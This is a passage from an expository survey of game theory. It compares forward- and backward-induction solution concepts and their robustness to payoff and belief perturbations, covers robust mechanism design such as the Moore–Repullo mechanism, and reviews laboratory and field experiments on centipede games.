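In Bob's model, no rational Ann would go on, because the most she could get by going on is 4. If she goes on anyway, EFR doesn't restrict what he expects her to do next, so he may go on or stop. Ann knows this and may go on in the hope that he will too. EFR now allows three outcomes: Ann stops at once, Bob stops after she goes on, or both go on and Ann then stops. Backward rationalizability still allows only the first, because Bob must expect her to choose 4 over 3 at her second turn, however he explains her first move.

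This reverses the usual relation between the concepts. When payoffs are common knowledge, every EFR outcome is backward-rationalizable, but here two EFR outcomes are not. Ann can gain by what Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call "playing dumb", because Bob can't see that her move is rational.

However, she gains very little by going on. If she thinks Bob will go on with probability q, going on gives her an expected payoff of 1 + 3q, which exceeds 4 − 1/n only when q is above 1 − 1/(3n). When n = 100, she has to be more than 99.6% sure that Bob will go on, and she risks 2.99 to gain 0.01. EFR permits this because it restricts which of Bob's strategies she may expect, not how confident she may be. The example proves that the outcome is possible but gives no reason to expect it often.

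The benchmark also contains a relevant tie. Ann gets 4 whether she stops at once or at her second turn, and her first choice separates the two endings. In the original tree, as Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2022) draw it, both payoffs are 2. Because of the tie, a tiny change in one payoff determines whether Bob can explain Ann's first move.

If stopping at once gives Ann 2, as in the original three-move game, the disagreement has to be large. Bob must take it to be common knowledge that this ending is worth more than 4 to her, an error of more than 2. If he also underestimates what she gets by stopping later, an error of slightly more than 1 in each payoff is enough. Ann would then need much less confidence than before that Bob will go on too, because going on is better for her once she thinks this more than one third likely. But both concepts still predict an immediate stop if all the players'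 views of every payoff, and of one another's views, differ from the true values by less than one half.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin conclude that forward induction is extremely sensitive to details of the model. The example supports that conclusion for games at or very near a tie. If every comparison that EFR relies on is strict, a small enough disagreement changes none of them. The margins found in the first step indicate how small the disagreement has to be.

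A prediction is robust if it excludes nothing that could occur in models arbitrarily close to the one analysed. Backward rationalizability is provably robust, even when players disagree about the payoff structure. The proof works because backward rationalizability limits beliefs at every point in the game, whereas extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) limits them only at points that some rational plan can reach, and small changes in payoffs can alter which points those are.

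The guarantee depends on what counts as close. Two lists are close if every payoff function on either one is similar to some payoff function on the other, however improbable the players think it is. Disagreements that arise only at very high levels of "what Ann thinks that Bob thinks" also count as small. But adding a single payoff function unlike any already on a list counts as a large change. In the original three-move game, suppose Bob is at first certain of the usual payoffs, but his list also includes payoffs that make going on twice best for Ann. If she surprises him by going on, he may conclude that she has those payoffs and go on too. Backward rationalizability then allows the same three endings as weak rationalizability, so it no longer gives a single prediction either.

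### Rare types and equilibrium outcomes

An older line of research assumes that players are in equilibrium and asks what happens if a player might, with small probability, have quite different payoffs. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine introduced this test in 1988. According to *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs* (Takahashi and Tercieux, 2020), the three kept the game tree but had chance first draw each player's type, with high probability on the types that have the original payoffs. They then asked which equilibria were limits of strict equilibria in such games. A refinement has little ground for rejecting a strict equilibrium, because each player would lose by deviating from it.

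Staying out in the coordination game is such a limit. Suppose Ann's option is worthless with probability ε and worth 2 otherwise. She enters and plays down if it is worthless, and stays out if it is worth 2. Bob plays right. When the option is worth 2, Ann would get at most 1 by entering. When it is worthless, she gets 1 by entering and playing down, and would get 0 from anything else. Bob sees only entrants who play down, so right gives him 3 and left gives him 0. An analyst who uses forward induction to reject staying out is assuming that this rare type of Ann does not exist.

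Takahashi and Tercieux impose the opposite requirement on an outcome. They call it robust if every game with sufficiently rare unusual types has an equilibrium in which the players with ordinary payoffs produce nearly that outcome. A single unusual type can therefore show that an outcome is not robust, and their example shows this for staying out. In it, an unusual Ann gets 2 by staying out, 3 from up whatever Bob does, and 0 from down, so she always enters and plays up. If an ordinary Ann always stayed out, Bob would take any entrant to be the unusual type and play left, and the ordinary Ann would then enter to get 3. She also can't sometimes stay out and sometimes enter. She would do so only if both gave her 2, so she would never enter and play down, which gives her at most 1. Every entrant would then play up, Bob would play left, and she would strictly prefer to enter.

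The two tests are therefore compatible on staying out. An analyst cannot safely exclude it, because some nearby games support it in a strict equilibrium, but she cannot count on it, because other nearby games have no equilibrium close to it. The outcome (3, 1) passes the Takahashi–Tercieux test, although it is no longer the only possibility. It remains an equilibrium outcome even when Ann's option may be worthless, because both types can enter and play up while Bob plays left.

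An outcome can pass the test even if the behaviour behind it fails. In another example, Ann can stop or go on, and if she goes on, Bob chooses left or right.

| How the game ends | Ordinary Ann, Bob | Unusual Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann goes on, Bob chooses left | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Ann goes on, Bob chooses right | 3, 0 | 4, 2 |

If Ann is certain to be ordinary, Bob would choose left if she went on, so she stops. Suppose instead that with probability ε she is unusual and always does better by going on. If an ordinary Ann were still certain to stop, Bob would conclude that anyone who went on was unusual and choose right, so an ordinary Ann would go on to get 3. In the equilibrium that Takahashi and Tercieux construct, an ordinary Ann goes on with probability ε/(1 − ε), so Bob thinks each type equally likely when she does. Left and right then each give him an expected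 payoff of 1, and he chooses each with probability 1/2. Going on therefore gives an ordinary Ann an expected payoff of 2, the same as stopping. As ε shrinks, the probability that she stops approaches 1, but Bob would still choose left only half the time if she went on.

Unless we assume equilibrium, even the outcome is uncertain. Under both backward rationalizability and EFR, Bob may be sure that an ordinary Ann stops and so choose right, while an ordinary Ann may foresee this and go on. In equilibrium, he cannot be wrong about how often she goes on.

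Takahashi and Tercieux prove that, for all but exceptional payoffs, every finite game has at least one robust equilibrium outcome, and that every robust outcome is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. In a perfect-information game with such payoffs, only the backward-induction outcome is robust. The result can again fail when payoffs are tied. If Ann alone chooses between two moves that each give her 0, adding a small bonus to either move determines her choice, so no outcome is robust to every small change in payoffs.

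The order of the limits matters when an analyst applies these theorems. Takahashi and Tercieux fix the game and then let the unusual types become rarer. Researchers who study reputation fix a small probability of unusual types and then make the game longer. A probability that is negligible in a four-move game may therefore matter in a game with hundreds of moves.

### Why no refinement survives richness

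In 1990, Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg studied repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies when players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. They found that only the first round can safely delete weakly dominated strategies and that later rounds must use strict dominance. Ben-Porath later linked this procedure to initial certainty of rationality. In the coordination game, the procedure removes only Ann's plan to enter and play down, and the surviving strategies can lead to (2, 2), (3, 1) or (0, 0).

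Later work allowed doubts that arise only in beliefs about beliefs. In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved for simultaneous-move games that any rationalizable action is the only rationalizable one in some model with beliefs arbitrarily close to the original. Their theorem requires richness, the assumption that every strategy is dominant under some payoffs the players treat as possible. In 2012, Yi-Chun Chen and Antonio Penta separately extended the result to sequential games. Chen worked with the table of strategies and payoffs, and Penta with optimal choices at each point in the tree. *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic Environments* (Penta, 2009), a forerunner of that work, showed that under richness almost all beliefs lead to a single prediction. Penta's solution concept is weak rationalizability, applied to players with given initial beliefs about payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz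 later covered games without a fixed end, such as bargaining and repeated games with discounting.

The proofs build chains of beliefs. In the coordination game, richness implies that Bob considers possible a version of Ann for whom entering and playing down is dominant. The resulting chain of beliefs makes staying out the only prediction.

1. Start with a Bob who is certain that he faces this Ann. He plays right.
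2. Take an Ann with the usual payoffs who is certain that she faces this Bob. She stays out.
3. Take a Bob who is almost certain that he faces the Ann from step 2, but leaves a tiny probability δ for the one who plays down. If Ann enters, Bayes' rule tells him that she is the latter, so he plays right.
4. Take an Ann with the usual payoffs who is certain that she faces the Bob from step 3. She stays out. Continue in the same way.

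After many steps, the players agree on the usual payoffs to within δ through many levels of belief, but Ann's only rationalizable choice is still to stay out, and Bob's is still right. A second chain, which starts from an Ann for whom up is dominant, leads to (3, 1). Pairing an Ann from the second chain with a Bob from the first produces the mismatch, because she enters and plays up while he plays right. Each of the three endings is therefore the only prediction in some nearby model, so any solution concept that excludes one of them is not robust.

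EFR excludes two of them when the players' payoffs are common knowledge, but under richness it gives the same predictions as weak rationalizability. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin reach this result by combining two facts. First, they prove that, for any fixed payoff structure, EFR is robust to small changes in initial beliefs. Second, under richness, no strict refinement of weak rationalizability is robust, so EFR can't be a strict refinement. The same argument applies to backward rationalizability. In plain terms, if every move would be justified by some payoffs on the list, no move can count as evidence against a plan.

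They take this as a reason to avoid richness in sequential games, since it leaves players almost nothing to learn from one another's moves. Richness is also a demanding assumption, because it must be common knowledge among the players that every strategy can be explained. But Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that almost any hierarchy of views about the payoff structure satisfies a much weaker version, in which richness holds at some level, even if only in what Ann thinks Bob thinks about Ann's list.

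They use this weaker version to prove that, for each outcome EFR allows, some sequence of models approaching the original has that outcome as its only EFR outcome. An analyst therefore cannot rule out any of these outcomes merely because another seems better supported by the original model. But in the perturbed three-move game, all three outcomes persist in every model close enough to it, so the theorem does not imply that predictions are usually unique.

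No such theorem holds for backward rationalizability. Suppose Ann may have payoffs that always make stopping at once best for her, or payoffs that always make going on twice best. If Bob initially gives the second payoffs any positive probability, he must go on when she does. If he gives them none, he may stop or go on, because when she surprises him by going on, he can decide that she slipped or that he was wrong about her payoffs. No small change in his beliefs makes stopping his only choice. Their 2021 paper therefore leaves open whether some sharper concept is also robust to disagreement about the payoff structure, and conjectures that a hybrid of backward and forward reasoning might be needed.

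### Keeping the payoff structure fixed

Many analysts are unsure of the players' beliefs but confident that they can rule out certain payoffs. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, studies this case by fixing an arbitrary payoff structure, rich or not, and varying only the initial beliefs about it. Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) is then a robust refinement of weak rationalizability, because whether a surprising move has a rational explanation depends on which payoffs are considered possible, and small changes in the initial beliefs don't change that set.

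For example, if the players in the coordination game treat only option values between 1.5 and 2.5 as possible, EFR gives (3, 1) under any initial beliefs about those values, while weak rationalizability still allows three endings. An analyst can also leave the initial beliefs unspecified. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* shows that EFR, computed from the payoff structure alone, includes every path that forward induction could predict once such beliefs are added.

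The results differ about the coordination game because they change different things.

| Source | What may change | Verdict on Ann staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine | rare types with very different payoffs | cannot be rejected, because some nearby game supports it in a strict equilibrium |
| Takahashi and Tercieux | rare types with very different payoffs | cannot be relied on, because some nearby game has no equilibrium close to it |
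| Chen; Penta | beliefs about beliefs, with a rich payoff structure | no robust concept excludes it |
| Piermont and Zuazo-Garin | the payoff structure, by small amounts | EFR still excludes it, since the payoffs are well away from a tie |
| Wang | initial beliefs, with the payoff structure fixed | EFR excludes it if no payoff on the list makes entering and playing down worthwhile |

The fourth verdict holds even for a large disagreement about payoffs if it arises only at a high level of belief. Each round of EFR uses one more level of the players' beliefs about each other. Three rounds are enough to reach (3, 1), so a disagreement that begins at the tenth level does not restore staying out as a prediction.

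*Misspecified Information in Dynamic Games*, a 2026 working paper, continues Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's project. According to Wang, it shows that EFR is robust to changes in initial beliefs when players may hold any hierarchy of beliefs about payoffs. Wang also notes that it implicitly assumes richness, because the possible payoffs include every utility function on the endings. The result is therefore compatible with the example in which the players disagree about the list.

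The choice between the concepts depends on whether the analyst can defend a short list of payoffs that players might consider possible. If she can, EFR's extra precision is robust to errors in initial beliefs. If a surprised player could plausibly think of payoffs that justify almost any plan, the analyst should compute weak rationalizability, because neither EFR nor backward rationalizability will exclude anything more.

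Wang also proposes an option between these two, relaxing only the assumption that seems doubtful. Weak rationalizability satisfies a theorem like those of Chen and Penta exactly when, for every strategy it allows, a player with the same information could hold other beliefs under which it allows only that strategy. This condition concerns infinitely many possible beliefs, but an analyst can check it by solving a finite set of optimization problems. When the condition fails, the same method can identify sharper predictions that are still robust.

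Wang applies the method to signalling games such as Beer–Quiche by allowing that Bob may already know whether Ann is strong. If Ann thinks he knows, she expects him to fight her only if she is weak, whatever she has for breakfast, so she has beer if she is strong and quiche if she is weak. These choices can start chains of beliefs like those above without payoffs that make every strategy dominant. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, almost all beliefs then lead to a single prediction. The strongest robust prediction can also be sharper than weak rationalizability at the original beliefs, under which everyone believes that only Ann knows her type. A small doubt about what players know can therefore narrow the prediction, whereas doubt about Ann's outside option widened it.

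## Designing rules when payoffs cannot be verified

A designer, such as a regulator or two firms writing a contract, chooses the rules of a game, whereas an analyst who predicts play takes them as given. The designer often can't check what the players know or want. Economists call the rules a mechanism and the designer's aim a social choice function, which assigns a desired outcome to each possible state of the world. A mechanism implements the function if, in every state, all the play that a solution concept predicts leads to the desired outcome. If the concept wrongly excludes some play, the designer may overlook play that leads to an undesired outcome.

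### A report, a challenge and a test

Moore and Repullo (1988) concluded that, in most settings with at least one private good, sequential mechanisms of no more than three stages can implement almost any such aim. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the idea with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. Ann wants to buy a good from Bob. It is worth 14 to her if its quality is high and 10 if low. Both know the quality, but a court cannot verify it, so a contract cannot simply tie the price to it. The designer wants Ann to pay what the good is worth to her.

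1. Ann reports high or low. If she reports high, she buys the good for 14 and the game ends.
2. If she reports low, Bob accepts or challenges. If he accepts, she buys the good for 10 and the game ends.
3. If he challenges, Ann pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If she buys, Bob receives both the price and the fine. If she refuses, Bob also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

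The example values the good equally for both players if the coin toss decides. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair.

| What happens | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports high | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Ann reports low, Bob accepts | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Bob challenges, Ann buys | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| Bob challenges, Ann refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

Suppose the quality is high. After a challenge, Ann would buy, because she would lose 1 by buying and 2 by refusing. Bob would therefore challenge a low report to get 15 instead of 10, so Ann reports high and gets 0 instead of −1. If the quality is low, Ann would refuse the test offer after a challenge, so Bob would accept a low report and Ann makes one. Backward induction predicts a truthful report in both cases.

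Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) gives the same reports and replies as backward induction. The theorem for perfect-information games guarantees this only when the quality is high, because low quality creates a relevant tie in which Ann gets −4 both from reporting high and from refusing after a challenge. But at either quality, EFR's first round leaves Ann only the better move at the test, which determines Bob's reply and then Ann's report.

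Ann can also lie in a Nash equilibrium. If the quality is high, she can report low and plan to refuse the test offer, and Bob can accept her report because he expects her to refuse. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because Ann would buy if she received the test offer. The mechanism therefore works only if Bob can rely on what Ann would do at a stage that truthful players never reach.

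### How small doubts bring the lie back

Aghion and colleagues let each player see an almost always accurate signal of the quality instead of the quality itself. In one version, Ann's signal is much more accurate than Bob's. Suppose she always reported her signal truthfully. If Bob saw a high signal and she reported low, he would attribute the mismatch to an error in his own signal. With equally likely qualities and an error parameter of 1%, he would be about 99.5% sure that the quality was low, so he would not challenge. Ann could therefore gain about 4 by reporting low after a high signal, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. Even with random play, no sequence of equilibria approaches truthful reports and correct challenges as the errors vanish.

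In another version, whenever the two signals disagree, the low one is almost certainly right. This version has an equilibrium in which Ann always reports low, Bob never challenges, and Ann would refuse the test offer.

- If Bob challenged, Ann would take it as a sign that he had seen a low signal. Even if her own signal was high, she would then be about 99.3% sure of low quality, using the same illustrative numbers. Refusing is better for her once that probability is above one half.
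- Bob expects her to refuse, so a challenge would give him −2 or −4, and accepting gives him 10.
- Ann expects him to accept, so after a high signal she gains about 4 by reporting low.

This is a sequential equilibrium because trembles can make a mistaken challenge far more likely when Bob has a low signal. If Ann knew the quality, she could infer from a surprising challenge only that Bob had departed from his plan, but if she has even the slightest doubt, she can also revise her belief about the quality. She pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14, however small the signal errors are.

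The general theorem concerns rules that are not Maskin monotonic. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it keeps selecting an outcome whenever a change of state does not lower that outcome in anyone's ranking. The pricing rule here is not Maskin monotonic, because it selects trade at 10 when quality is low but trade at 14 when quality is high, even though the rise in quality does not lower trade at 10 in either player's ranking.

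Aghion and colleagues consider settings with finitely many states and mechanisms with finitely many stages and messages. Players see all past moves but may move simultaneously. Suppose such a mechanism implements a non-Maskin-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium when the state is common knowledge. Then there is a sequence of ever smaller doubts about the state along which the outcomes of some sequential equilibria do not approach the desired one in at least one state. Any mechanism that implements such a rule must have a Nash equilibrium like Ann's lie, and the proof chooses the doubts so that this becomes a sequential equilibrium.

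The theorem shows only that some small doubts are harmful, and it does not imply that players will choose the bad equilibrium. The stronger claim, that truth-telling disappears, applies to Moore–Repullo mechanisms. Even there, another equilibrium might come close to the desired outcome. Maskin-monotonic rules can escape the problem under mild extra conditions. The theorem also requires exact implementation, so it does not cover virtual implementation, in which mechanisms only come arbitrarily close to the desired outcome.

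The perturbations leave each player's payoffs in each state unchanged, so they do not need the rare types with unusual payoffs that can overturn forward induction in a given game. But they do allow unusual patterns of information. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that players typically know their own preferences better than others do, and therefore studies a narrower class of doubts. This is a strong objection to the bad equilibrium above, in which Ann trusts Bob's signal about her value more than her own. It does not restore truth-telling, which failed when Ann's signal was better.

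### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that mechanisms of this kind failed to produce the predicted truthful reports in a substantial number of cases, even though both traders knew the good's value. Many of the lies came from participants who doubted their partners' rationality.

The payoffs in the example show why such pessimism matters. If Ann thinks Bob will challenge a false report with probability c, she expects 4 − 5c from lying, so honesty is better for her only when c is above 80%. Bob gains from a challenge only if he thinks the chance that Ann will refuse the test offer is below 5/17, or about 29%. Backward induction sets the first probability to 100% and the second to zero.

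Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, studied a setting in which a seller first chooses how much effort to make, which affects the good's value to the buyer. The buyer then reports the value, and the seller may challenge the report. A challenged buyer pays a fine and receives a test offer. If she refuses it, there is no trade and the seller also pays a fine. A further problem was that sellers were reluctant to challenge false reports, because the fines led buyers to retaliate even against justified challenges. Additional treatments included one with a lower fine and one with intensive training.

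*Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) accounts for this pattern by changing the payoffs. Each player maximizes her own money minus ψλ times the other player's money, where ψ is the most she would pay to destroy one unit of the other player's money. λ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how aggrieved she is at getting less than the pricing rule would give her.

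In the example with 14 and 10, Ann is fully aggrieved if Bob challenges her, so λ is 1. If the quality is high, refusing the test offer costs her 1 and Bob 17. She therefore refuses if ψ is above 1/17, meaning she would give up about 6 cents to cost him a dollar. If Bob expects this, a challenge costs him 12 and Ann 6, so he accepts the lie unless he is willing to pay at least 2 for every 1 he takes from her.

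The designer cannot easily make retaliation expensive. The test price must be above 5, so that Ann refuses to buy if the quality is low, and below 7, so that she buys if it is high. Refusing to buy after a fair challenge therefore costs her less than 2. Lowering the fine also has limits, because at a test price of 6, a fine of 8 would leave Ann no worse off for lying, even if Bob were certain to challenge.

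Fehr and colleagues instead redesigned the mechanism so that a false report makes the seller feel wronged, which gives him his own reason to challenge it. Truth-telling and efficiency were both high under the new version. The theory still relies on information that a designer rarely has, because it assumes that the players know each other's taste for retaliation.

### Designing for backward rationalizability

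Another way to make a mechanism safer is to require it to work under a more permissive solution concept. In 2009, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied robust implementation, in which a single mechanism must work whatever the players believe about one another's payoff types. They found that simultaneous mechanisms can achieve little when one player's information affects another's value. Suppose each of n bidders values a good at her own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types. If γ is above 1/(n − 1), a simultaneous mechanism can implement only rules that choose the same outcome for all types, even if it only has to implement them approximately.

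Penta applied backward rationalizability to robust implementation with sequential mechanisms in 2015. The concept suits this purpose because it includes every strategy that is played, under some beliefs about types, in what Catonini and Penta call an interim perfect equilibrium. If every backward-rationalizable strategy leads to the desired outcome, so does every such equilibrium. The designer can check this by working backwards, without solving for the equilibria under each possible set of beliefs.

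The Moore–Repullo mechanism fails this test once the players see signals instead of the quality. The equilibrium in which Ann always reports low also meets the weaker conditions of interim perfect equilibrium, so its strategies are backward rationalizable. A designer who used the test would have found the problem without having to guess which small doubt would cause it.

### Designing for forward induction

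The test may also reject mechanisms that would work if players drew conclusions from one another's moves. In 2016, Christoph Müller showed that sequential mechanisms can virtually implement considerably more when they are designed for extensive-form rationalizability. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning*, by Battigalli and Catonini, illustrates his result with three bidders.

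Ann, Bob and Cora each have a type of 0 (low) or 1 (high), and each values the good at their own type plus two thirds of the sum of the others' types. The designer wants to give every high type an equal chance of getting the good and to charge them 90% of its expected value to them. Simultaneous mechanisms can't do this, because the weight on the others' types, two thirds, is above 1/(3 − 1), or one half. Sequential mechanisms can't do it under weak rationalizability either.

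In the proposed mechanism, the three players report low or high in turn, and each sees the earlier reports. If Ann reports high, Bob has a third option, "discount". The results below are for the cases where Ann reports high and Bob reports high or chooses discount, plus one case where he reports low.

| Reports by Ann, Bob and Cora | Chances of getting the good | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| high, low, low | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
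| high, high, low | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 |
| high, high, high | one third each | 0.7 each |
| high, discount, low | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 1.4, 0.015, 0 |
| high, discount, high | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.7, 0.03, 0.7 |

EFR then proceeds roughly as follows.

1. A low Cora reports low unless both others have done so.
2. A high Bob never reports low. Suppose Ann has reported high but is really low, and Cora is low too, so the good is worth 1 to him. Reporting high would give him 0.5 − 0.75, a loss of 0.25. The discount gives him 0.02 − 0.015, a gain of 0.005, which is better than the 0 he gets from reporting low.
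3. A low Ann reports low. She could gain by lying only if both others were high but reported low, and a high Bob no longer does that.
4. If Ann reports high, the others therefore conclude that she is high. The good is then worth at least 5/3 to a high Bob. If Cora is low, reporting high gives him 0.083 and the discount gives him 0.018, so he reports high.
5. The remaining rounds rule out the other false reports and the discount itself.

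All types end up reporting truthfully. Nobody uses the discount, but without it the second step would fail, and a low Ann could still hope that a high Bob would report low.

Backward rationalizability gives a different answer at the fourth step. If Bob was certain that Ann was low, he may treat her high report as a mistake and keep that belief. If he also expects Cora to be low, he chooses the discount. When Ann and Bob are in fact high and Cora is low, he then gets the good with probability 2% instead of 50%. The mechanism works only if Bob takes Ann's report as evidence of her type.

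### Why beliefs about types cannot add outcomes

Müller's result left open whether such a mechanism still works when players have particular beliefs about types, for example because everyone knows that high types are rare. It might not, because an added restriction on beliefs can allow outcomes that EFR excludes, as the local custom did in the coordination game.

Battigalli and Catonini prove that this cannot happen if the restrictions concern only what each type initially believes about the other players' types. In a finite game, EFR with these restrictions allows at least one path of play for every combination of types, and every path it allows is also allowed under EFR without them. The same inclusion holds after each round of deletion.

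Their signalling example shows why the theorem covers paths and not strategies. Ann has type x, y or z and chooses left or right. Bob sees her choice but not her type, and replies with a or b after left, or c, d or e after right.

| Ann's type | Left, a | Left, b | Right, c | Right, d | Right, e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| y | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
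| z | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without restrictions, right is eliminated for type x in round 1, because left is always better for her. Bob then has no reason to choose e, so right is eliminated for type y. Only type z could still choose right, so Bob would respond to right with c. Right is then eliminated for z too. All types choose left, and Bob responds with a or b.

Now suppose Bob is initially certain that Ann is of type z. Given his remaining strategies, right then becomes unattractive to type z before it does to type y. If Ann chooses right anyway, the best available explanation is that she is of type y, so Bob replies with d instead of c. All types still choose left, but Bob now replies to left only with a. The restriction leaves only one of the original two outcomes, and Bob's reply to right is now one that EFR had ruled out.

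Because of such reversals, the proof cannot simply compare the surviving strategies round by round. Battigalli and Catonini instead construct a chain of procedures between the two versions of EFR. Each procedure imposes the restrictions one round later than the previous one, and they show that this delay can add paths but never remove any. To compare neighbouring procedures, they replace an opponent's strategy with another that behaves identically on the paths still in play, though perhaps not elsewhere. The proof also shows that completing EFR before applying the restrictions gives the same paths.

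The replacement preserves the opponent's type, so it respects any restriction on initial beliefs about types. A restriction on beliefs about behaviour might permit the original strategy but forbid the replacement. The custom in the coordination game was a restriction of this kind.

The theorem's conclusion can also fail when restrictions apply to what players believe about types after a surprise. The two procedures may lead a player to different conclusions about who made the surprising move, and a restriction may allow only one of them. Because the chain rule links later beliefs to earlier ones, the restriction can also rule out beliefs at points that play was expected to reach. Battigalli and Catonini give a counterexample for such restrictions, so the theorem's condition cannot simply be dropped.

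Only the path of play matters to a designer, because it determines who gets the good and what each player pays. Therefore, if a mechanism virtually implements a rule under EFR without any assumption about beliefs, it also does so whatever the players initially believe about types, whether or not those beliefs come from a common prior. This holds even when some moves are hidden, provided that players remember what they have seen and done.

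This theorem guarantees that a mechanism still works after restrictions are added only if it already works under EFR without them. Suppose that in the Moore–Repullo example only Ann knows what the good is worth to her, and Bob may believe anything about it. Bob may accept a low report because he thinks it is true, and if Ann values the good at 14, she may lie because she expects him to accept. EFR allows this lie even without added restrictions, so the theorem does not guarantee that this mechanism works.

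### What the designer still has to assume

The approaches make different assumptions about knowledge, reasoning and payoffs, none of which a court or regulator can verify directly.

| The designer relies on | Beliefs that may vary | What she still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in Moore and Repullo | none about the state | Players know the state exactly and play an equilibrium. |
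| Backward rationalizability | any beliefs about types, including after a surprise | Players always expect rational play from then on. |
| EFR | any initial beliefs about types | Players explain surprises by the most sophisticated rational plan, and no custom or restriction on later beliefs interferes. |

All three also require a correct list of the payoffs that players might have. The buyers in the experiments by Fehr and colleagues violated this assumption. Their retaliation can make sense for someone who is willing to pay to hurt a trading partner, and it did not come from a mistaken belief about the good's value. Neither kind of robust implementation covers such a buyer unless the designer includes her among the possible types. A designer who does so must solve the design problem again, because a buyer may then refuse the test offer out of resentment rather than because she places a low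 value on the good.

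## Weighing the concepts against observed play

The buyers who retaliated against justified challenges knew the rules and the sums at stake, and the designer's prediction still failed. When any laboratory prediction based on backward or forward reasoning fails, the players may have reasoned differently, or they may have wanted something other than money.

The experimenter also needs a game in which the concepts differ. In perfect-information games without relevant ties, backward induction and EFR can differ only in how players reply to a surprise, and the experimenter sees such a reply only after a player makes a move that both concepts exclude. Many experimenters therefore use the strategy method, in which each player states beforehand what she would do at every turn. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) cites a review of two-player sequential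 games which concluded that the method does not generally distort behaviour. The method may suit tests of forward induction less well, since a player who only imagines a surprise may not try as hard to explain it as one who has just seen it.

### Centipede games

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. A player who stops gets more than she would if her opponent stopped at the next turn, but less than she would if the game reached her own next turn and she stopped then. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) used a six-turn version in *Checkmate*.

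| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at turn 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player stops at turn 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | $8 | $32 |
| First player stops at turn 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player stops at turn 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

If both players care only about their own money, the second player stops at turn 6 to get $128 instead of $64. The first player therefore stops at turn 5, and so on back to turn 1. EFR predicts the same ending, so a game that lasts beyond turn 1 counts against both EFR and backward induction. Weak rationalizability, which requires common belief in rationality only at the start, allows the game to end at any of the first five turns.

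McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the pioneering experiments. Only 37 of their 662 games ended at the first turn, and 23 reached the final node. According to EconPort, an online economics resource, 7% of first players stopped at once in the version with four moves, 1% in the version with six moves and 15% in the version with higher stakes.

These rates don't show that the players were irrational. In the game above, a first player who goes on gets $2 if her opponent stops next, but she can get $16 if he goes on. Going on is better for her if she thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that he will go on too. The amounts double from turn to turn, so the same threshold applies at every turn except the last.

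McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players go on because they believe a few opponents are altruists. Suppose the second player weights his own money at 7/9 and the first player's at 2/9. At turn 6, stopping is worth (7 × 128 + 2 × 32)/9 to him, or about 107, and going on is worth the same amount, (7 × 64 + 2 × 256)/9. If he gives the first player's money slightly more weight, he goes on at every turn. The model McKelvey and Palfrey fitted to their data assumes that about 5% of players always go on and that everyone makes some errors. A selfish player who may be facing such an altruist has good reason to go on early and stop later.

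Adding altruists to the list of possible payoffs has the same effect as adding an Ann with a worthless outside option to the coordination game. Backward rationalizability and EFR then both allow a selfish player to go on at every turn except turn 6. So when players go on early, this is evidence against common belief that everyone is rational and selfish, but not against any one player's rationality. At turn 6, however, no belief about the opponent can make going on profitable.

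### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to working backwards, so one might expect them to stop early. In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of games between chess players ended at the first turn. All 26 grandmasters who had the chance to stop there did so. Chess players stopped less often when they faced students, which fits Palacios-Huerta and Volij's view that play depends on a player's rationality and her assessment of her opponent's rationality.

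Levitt and colleagues closely followed the design of that field experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9% of 102 games ended at turn 1, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there. First players who continued earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have had by stopping immediately. But 37% of the second players who reached turn 6 also continued, even though doing so was certain to cost them $64.

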